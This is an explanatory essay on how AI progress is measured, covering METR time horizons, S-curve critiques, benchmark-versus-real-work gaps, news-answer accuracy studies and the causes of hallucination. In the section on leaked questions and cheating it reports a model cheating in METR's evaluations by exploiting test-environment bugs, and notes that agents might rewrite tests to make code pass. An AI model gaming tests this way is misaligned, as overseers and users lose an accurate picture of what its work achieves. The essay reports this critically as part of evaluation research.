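The dividing line is also slightly unclear. In the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the curves can't show which change mattered most.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted results best, and there was no sign of acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in recent training. The data may also have been too limited to show an acceleration, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

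Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. They also overlap in what they test, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. This evidence doesn't establish that assistants have improved two or three times as fast since 2024 at other tasks, such as helping with cover letters.

### One hour to 27 hours in 20 months

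When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 185 days for 2024 and around 135 days for 2025 up to August. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put it at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

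The next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The November doubling time of 110 days is about half the original seven months, but no shorter than the 89 days METR reported in January. Growth in the time horizon therefore clearly accelerated once, with no sign of a second acceleration during 2026. The small difference between 89 and 110 days is not evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different tasks. A single company could still have sped up more recently, as METR concluded about Anthropic, while the best models overall kept to the same trend.

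The longest horizon rose from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as in the older trend, it would have reached only about 7 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have reached about 47 hours. A fitted trend also uses the models in between, so it may not match exactly a calculation from the first and last.

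The calculation is also rough because METR changed the tasks along the way. An earlier change, in January 2026, shows how much this can matter, because METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the same models' horizons.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | 95% range on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
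| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

When METR added tasks to its test suite, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than an hour, although the model was the same. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it considered natural when adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

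The one-hour starting point looks fairly reliable, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored about an hour on both sets. The 27-hour figure is less certain, but even if it were twice the true value, the doubling time would still be 5.3 months. The figure would have to be nearly four times too high to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

These horizons apply to work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment.

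### Did progress level off in 2025?

The most explicit case for a slowdown comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (date − midpoint)))

Growth on this curve looks exponential at first. The horizon gains the most minutes per month at the midpoint, then fewer as it approaches the ceiling. The constant k sets how quickly this happens. In the best fit, the midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had thought any such turning point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

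An S-curve with a known midpoint gives a testable prediction of its ceiling, because the horizon at the midpoint is exactly half the ceiling. METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve passed through 100 to 110 minutes at its June midpoint, it would level off at about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed this ceiling in late 2025, with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same older tasks, but the result wasn't decisive because its 95% range started at 1.8 hours. METR added a result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

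Even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling. On the newer tasks, o3 scored 121 minutes rather than 94, but adjusting for this raises the ceiling only to about four hours. By November, the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported was nearly eight times the original ceiling, so the time horizon did not level off in 2025.

The S-curve's average squared error on the earlier data had been less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential, partly because the S-curve had one more number to adjust and partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A 20% error is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and one minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, the GPT-5.1 Codex Max error counts about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. METR fitted its exponential by minimizing errors in the logarithm, which gives a 20% error the same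 weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies an S-curve for the underlying language model by one for reasoning. The curves' midpoints were in November 2024 and June 2026. The combined model stayed close to METR's old exponential trend until July 2026 and then fell below it. The old trend gives about 7 hours for November, so the combined model predicted less than that, which was also much too low unless the new tasks inflated the measured horizon about fourfold.

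The general idea behind the two-part model is harder to refute. Each new technique may follow its own S-curve, and overall growth can look exponential as long as new techniques arrive before the gains from older ones run out. Ge and colleagues suggest that reasoning took over from pretraining in this way. The rapid fall in pretraining loss during 2026 might be another example. But if every year of continued growth can be attributed to another breakthrough, the idea doesn't predict when growth will slow. Ge and colleagues accept that statistics can't predict whether the next breakthrough will come, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

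The newer results don't rule out a much higher ceiling either. METR doesn't fit S-curves because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. An S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started on. That gap is too small to detect when the error range for a single model covers a factor of four or more. A ceiling of 300 hours would be compatible with everything METR has measured so far.

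### Error ranges and saturated tasks

The error ranges widen as models become able to complete most of the tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, which requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January 2026 collection had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The results on a handful of long tasks can therefore move the estimate for a strong model by many hours. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

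By April 2026, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The November update included harder tasks to address this problem, but long tasks are expensive to make. To have two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

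Only adding more tasks can narrow the range by much, because running a model on the same task again often gives the same result. If the runs were independent, as METR's basic formula assumes, all the runs for a given model and task would agree about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they agreed 83% of the time.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failures included, which raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were off by as much as skilled people typically differ from each other, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

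But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too short by the same factor, correcting them doesn't change the growth between them. A rise from 1 hour to 27 becomes a rise from 2.3 hours to 62, which is still 27-fold.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would not cancel out. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown even faster than METR estimates.

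### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a person needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was not much harder for the models than one that takes 3.

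A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves against METR's approach on held-back tasks, the curves predicted success better on all 12 scores. Most of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon estimates were outside METR's 95% ranges.

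The correction matters most for the period around GPT-4, when the best models were crossing the flat stretch. The rise since March 2025 began at about an hour, above that stretch, so the correction affects it less. The overall trend also changes little. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to record well how models rank on software tasks and how far apart they are, even where its minutes are wrong.

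Horizons beyond about 30 hours could mislead in new ways, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length there. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. If it rises more steeply, steady improvement would look like a slowdown.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much poorer guide to how often models succeed at it. When METR tried the method on video understanding, it found little relationship between the two. A time horizon for video understanding would therefore be close to meaningless, even with accurate human timings.

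### What would "twice as capable" mean?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. We need such a scale to say that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Lewis argues that existing scores only measure things related to capability, so equal gains in a score may reflect unequal gains in capability.

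Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. The ECI's zero is arbitrary too. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but if Epoch AI had set the two models at 50 and 30, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher, and the index would fit the benchmarks equally well.

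The same growth can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a chart of it in hours curves steeply upwards, while a chart of the number of doublings is a straight line. The ECI resembles the second chart, because a model's ability in the logistic formula corresponds to the logarithm of its time horizon. Steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress. Mollick's linear and exponential futures are different predictions only if he specifies the scale.

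Claims of acceleration are open to the same objection. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, assumes that a point at the top of the company's index represents as much improvement as one lower down. If high points are easier to gain, as minutes were easier to gain between 2 and 30, part of the speed-up comes from the scale.

Lewis's argument is a good reason to doubt precise claims about how much more capable models have become, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress accelerated in 2024. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index use different scales, so it is unlikely that all three began to exaggerate progress just as reasoning models appeared. WeirdML is a better reason for caution, because it suggests the acceleration was narrower than the other three measures imply.

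A time horizon can also be useful without measuring capability in general. A software company that wants to give four-hour jobs to AI models can use METR's chart to estimate roughly when models will manage half of them, if its jobs resemble METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check whether the result is right, which is seldom true of office work.

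## Do higher test scores mean better results in real work?

Higher test scores usually mean better results in real work, but the results improve less than the scores suggest, and how much they improve depends on the kind of work. By November 2026, the best public models could complete programming tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours about half the time on METR's tests. Inside OpenAI, agents were completing slightly under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These figures measure different things, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but part of it is probably real.

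### What automatic grading misses

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, because paying people to judge thousands of answers is slow and expensive. For programming tasks, the computer usually runs the model's code and checks whether it gives the right results. But people who maintain software also need code that others can read and change later.

METR (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to check whether code that passes tests is ready to use. For each task, it restored the project to its state before a human programmer did the work, then gave the task to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Fixing it would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced programmer needed for the whole task.

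The agent therefore saved about two-thirds of the work on 38% of the tasks, or roughly a quarter overall, before subtracting the time spent reading its failed attempts. The 38% test score overstated how much the agent helped, but a maintainer who accepted none of its code would have been wrong to call it useless.

Later models had the same problem to a lesser degree. METR asked maintainers to review solutions that agents had written up to late 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

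### Leaked questions and cheating

Benchmark questions often end up on public web pages and then in the text companies use to train models. A model can then score well by reproducing a memorized answer it could not have worked out. To test for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a well-known benchmark. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the best models did about equally well on both sets. Leaks had inflated some scores but couldn't account for the leading models' progress.

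Models can also cheat during the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when, instead of solving the problem, it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The same habit can cause harm at work, where an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead.

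### Vague requests and weak steps

A fair benchmark has to give complete instructions, but ordinary requests seldom do. Someone who asks for slides for Thursday's meeting may not mention who will be there or what the attendees already know, which a colleague would know or ask about.

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

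Small error rates also compound over long jobs. If any mistake ruins the result, an assistant that scores 95% on a benchmark of single steps succeeds at only about 36% (0.95^20) of jobs with 20 such steps.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the assistant notices some of its mistakes, and too simple if some steps are much harder than others.

| A job of 20 steps | Jobs finished correctly |
|---|---|
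| Every step succeeds 95% of the time | 36% |
| The same, but the assistant catches and repairs half its mistakes | 60% |
| 19 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time | 41% |
| 19 steps always succeed and one succeeds 50% of the time | 50% |
| 19 steps succeed 99% of the time and a person does the hard one correctly | 83% |

Suppose a model is good at 19 of a task's 20 steps but succeeds at the remaining step only half the time. Perfecting the 19 steps would help only a little, yet those may well be the steps that benchmarks measure. A person who reliably does the weak step doubles the success rate. An assistant can therefore be very useful to somebody who works alongside it long before it can do the job alone.

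### Twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

METR's chart of time horizons is famous well outside AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of office workers. Futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this is badly misleading. He had already been skeptical of self-improving AI in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In November he compared the benchmark trend with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work.

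He mostly uses time horizons at 80% success. For benchmarks, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. He also uses *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. He then divides each figure by the horizon in the companies' own data.

| Source of the projected 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's in-house horizon | Times Google's in-house horizon |
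|---|---|---|
| ECI scores, matched to the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| ECI scores of the leading models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The projection for the leading models is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 for OpenAI and by 177 for Google gives in-house horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the converted scores or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap was widening.

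He thinks forecasters did the best they could before such data existed, and that many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate".

The companies' data also show large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of their checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Computers can test much of that software automatically, so how easily a task can be verified doesn't fully explain the gap. Perhaps inference code is hard because each change has to fit into a large existing system.

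### How much of the gap is real?

Naam lists three objections to his comparison, and all have some merit. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. ECI scores track the logarithm of the time horizon, so a fairly small error in the conversion can produce a large error in hours. If the conversion is off by two doublings, the ratio is four times too high.

METR's tests suggest the 133-fold figure is too high. In November, they gave a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. Naam's conversion gives almost the same horizon at 80% success for the leading models of more than two months earlier. On METR's tests, the 80% horizons of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only about a fifth to a tenth of their 50% horizons. If that pattern still holds, 27 hours at 50% means about 3 to 5 hours at 80%. This is 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a huge gap but much less than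 133 times.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published much less, which he calls irresponsible. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. But an Anthropic lead can explain only part of the gap. It may explain why the ratio is 133 for the leading models and 33 for OpenAI's own model, but it can't explain the 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's model with itself.

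The last objection is that real work may include impossible tasks. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's collection, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to make a hopeless idea work. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect model could complete at most 80%. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a typical success curve like METR's, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, while the 50% horizon would shrink by only a third.

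Comparing the 50% horizons is therefore safer. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which puts their 50% horizon at roughly two hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 13 times as long.

Even this ratio depends on whose time is counted. METR measures how long a task takes someone capable who is new to the project. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's figures as based on estimates of how long a task would take a human, and the people estimating may well be thinking of a colleague who already knows the project. On a few of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A difference of that size could account for most or all of the 13-fold gap.

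Naam's ratios are a poor measure of how much benchmarks overstate ability, because they compare figures based on different tasks and different ways of measuring time. His practical warning is much stronger. A company that hands AI 27-hour projects because of METR's chart will be disappointed, since its own staff would probably finish many of METR's "27-hour" tasks in a few hours.

The slower growth inside OpenAI would be worse news for optimists than the size of the gap. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's does, a 13-fold gap would be a delay of just over a year. A widening gap means agents are improving more slowly at real work than on tests. But Naam has only four months of data from one company, and researchers probably gave agents harder and vaguer jobs as the agents improved. OpenAI could check this by saving a few hundred requests from June and giving them to each new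 model.

### Work that calls for judgment

METR has begun to test work that no program can grade. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

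METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Telling a good argument from a plausible bad one matters in a lot of ordinary work, such as reviewing a business plan, even though most people don't need an assistant to grade philosophy.

Models are improving at these tasks. METR described recent ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness, or the best designs were sound but METR learned nothing it wanted to know from them.

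It is also unclear how fast models are improving, because ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

The answer depends mainly on how much reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics improves judgment in other fields. A model that has learned to look for mistakes in its proofs may also find more mistakes in a contract. But training can reward the model for a correct proof within minutes, while a company may need years to discover that it chose the wrong product to develop.

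### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known test of AI in real work is METR's experiment of early 2025, in which AI slowed programmers down although they thought it had sped them up. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, averaging about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill couldn't explain the result. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

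Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
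| Measured result | 19% more (95% range: 2% to 39% more) |

With AI, the programmers took about 2 hours and 23 minutes to finish a task that would have taken two hours without it, but they believed it had taken about 1 hour and 36 minutes. Waiting for a model to write code may feel easier than writing it by hand, even when it takes longer.

The slowdown doesn't show that the models were bad at programming. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than most people would. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and discarding the rest took time. Their projects also had high standards, many of which were unwritten and therefore unavailable to the models.

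Other programmers had done better with even older tools. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those given an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and the less experienced gained the most. Counting tasks can overstate the gain, because people can split the same work into more pieces.

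### The result a year later

METR no longer thinks the 19% slowdown it found describes current assistants, though people still quote it as if it did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says newer models appear to speed programmers up materially.

METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

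METR thinks the true gains were larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half of their tasks by hand. Others joined but left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, METR sees only one of them among six tasks and measures a saving of 8%.

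Agents caused another measurement problem because programmers had started to run several at once. Suppose a programmer starts three agents at the same time on tasks that would each take him an hour by hand, and each finishes after 75 minutes. A trial that timed each task separately would record a slowdown, even though he finished three hours' work in 75 minutes.

METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring the effect of AI on programmers, and has been looking at alternatives, such as automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Models have also improved a great deal since the follow-up. AI probably speeds up experienced programmers considerably more in December 2026 than it did in these trials, but we can't infer from the trials how much more.

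### When a better model saves time

How much a better model helps depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand. You give it to an assistant, check the result, and do the job yourself if the assistant has failed. On average, you spend the checking time, plus two hours multiplied by the chance of failure.

| Time to check the result | Assistant succeeds 50% of the time | Assistant succeeds 80% of the time |
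|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 70 minutes | 130 minutes | 94 minutes |

An assistant that fails half the time still saves 50 minutes if its work is quick to check, but it wastes ten minutes if the check is slow. With the slow check, it saves time only if it succeeds on more than 58% of jobs. Two people can therefore use the same model and disagree about whether it is any good. The person with the slow check may see no benefit from several new models in a row and then a large benefit from the next.

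So test gains should reach real work soonest when a request is self-contained and the user can quickly see whether the result is right. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a few rows. Gains come more slowly on large shared projects, where the assistant lacks knowledge that the staff have never written down. There is least reason to expect gains when the hard part is deciding what to do, because METR's tests of judgment show some progress, but from a very low level.

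Faster work on each task may also benefit the finished product less than one would expect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies release new versions moderately faster, but he thinks it is still unclear whether their users are better off. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, such as deciding which one comes next. If he is right, that remaining work will limit how fast a whole project can go, even if the assistant passes every test.

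## Are everyday answers getting better, and why do some users say they are getting worse?

AI assistants get more everyday questions right than they did two years ago, though they still make serious mistakes and have improved unevenly. Some complaints that assistants have got worse are also correct, because a company can make a product worse without weakening the model inside it. Others probably come from people who now expect more or ask for help with harder tasks.

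### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of assistants on ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written which answer, according to DW (2025), one of the broadcasters.

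| Answers with a significant problem | BBC only, December 2024 | BBC only, May–June 2025 | All 22 broadcasters, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |

The 45% includes problems other than false answers, though people often quote it as the share of answers that were false. The most common problem was sourcing, such as citing a page that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, the better figure is the 20% of answers with accuracy problems, and all four assistants were within two points of it.

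Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. In late May, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope in some answers, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

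The BBC's two rounds are the best evidence of change, but they are small, with 362 answers in the first and 237 in the second. The fall from 51% to 37% is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could easily be luck. Much of the fall in accuracy problems came from Gemini, which dropped from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy, which is unsurprising for ChatGPT because it ran on GPT-4o both times. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate how much the products improved.

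The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the larger study. This makes them more useful when they can answer correctly, but riskier when they can't. The EBU cites a similar drop in refusals in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled.

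The study doesn't seem to have been repeated by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. But other tests from 2026 are somewhat encouraging. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that six chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than four search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't show that the 20% has fallen, because questions with a false premise are only one kind of news question.

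Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, found that many answers were accurate and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave old rules as current ones, or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Such errors can cost people money. The British consumer organization Which? found Copilot wrongly telling people that they are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is canceled or delayed.

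### Knowing more and guessing less

News studies test whole products, including their search tools. To see whether the models themselves have become more reliable, the testing company Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions without letting them search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The instructions tell the model that it is better to decline than to be wrong. Its main result is a net score:

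net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A model scores zero if it never answers or if it is right as often as it is wrong. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A year later the best score was 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. We can roughly reconstruct how the two leaders reached their scores from the published accuracy and net scores.

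| | Claude 4.1 Opus, leader in November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 79% |
| Wrong | about 31% | about 12% |
| Partly right, or declined | about 33% | about 9% |
| Net score | 4.8 | 67 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right | about 49% | about 57% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, and the true improvement is probably larger because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the figure in the last row, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, did not improve. Fable 5.2 makes fewer mistakes mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

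Google's Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they have evidently learned to decline some questions. But a low rate alone doesn't make a model good, because a model can get one by declining nearly everything. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B.

With web search, AI assistants can answer almost all simple factual questions correctly. GPT-5 with search got 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and about 3% of that benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, follow-up questions from another model, and a requirement to cite sources. Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested,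 hallucinated on about 30% of claims with web search and about 60% without it.

Some of those claims may have been true but badly cited, and the questions were deliberately obscure, so 30% is much higher than most people would see in daily use. The increase in errors later in a conversation probably applies to daily use too, because a model tends to build on its earlier mistakes. Someone who suspects an error may do better to start a new chat than to argue.

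Progress has been slowest in stopping models from recommending software packages that don't exist, a fault programmers know well. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated a 2024 test on five newer models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it named, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024. The newer group included cheap models but none of the strongest of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models, though many people use cheap ones.

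### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains how hallucinations arise and why they survive later training. It first shows that a model would pick up errors during pretraining even if every sentence it read were true.

Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier job of recognizing one. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones and asks the model to sort them. It can do this using the probability it gives each statement, by accepting those above a cutoff. Its error rate when it writes statements is then at least:

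2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers and E the number of plausible wrong ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and it tends to be small after pretraining. If the model is asked for the birthday of somebody it has never read about, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is almost zero. The model can only guess at random whether a given date is right, so it misjudges half of them. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for the dates it answers with, about the same as for a person guessing a stranger's birthday.

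Facts that appear only once in the training text cause similar trouble. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that when many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear often in the text.

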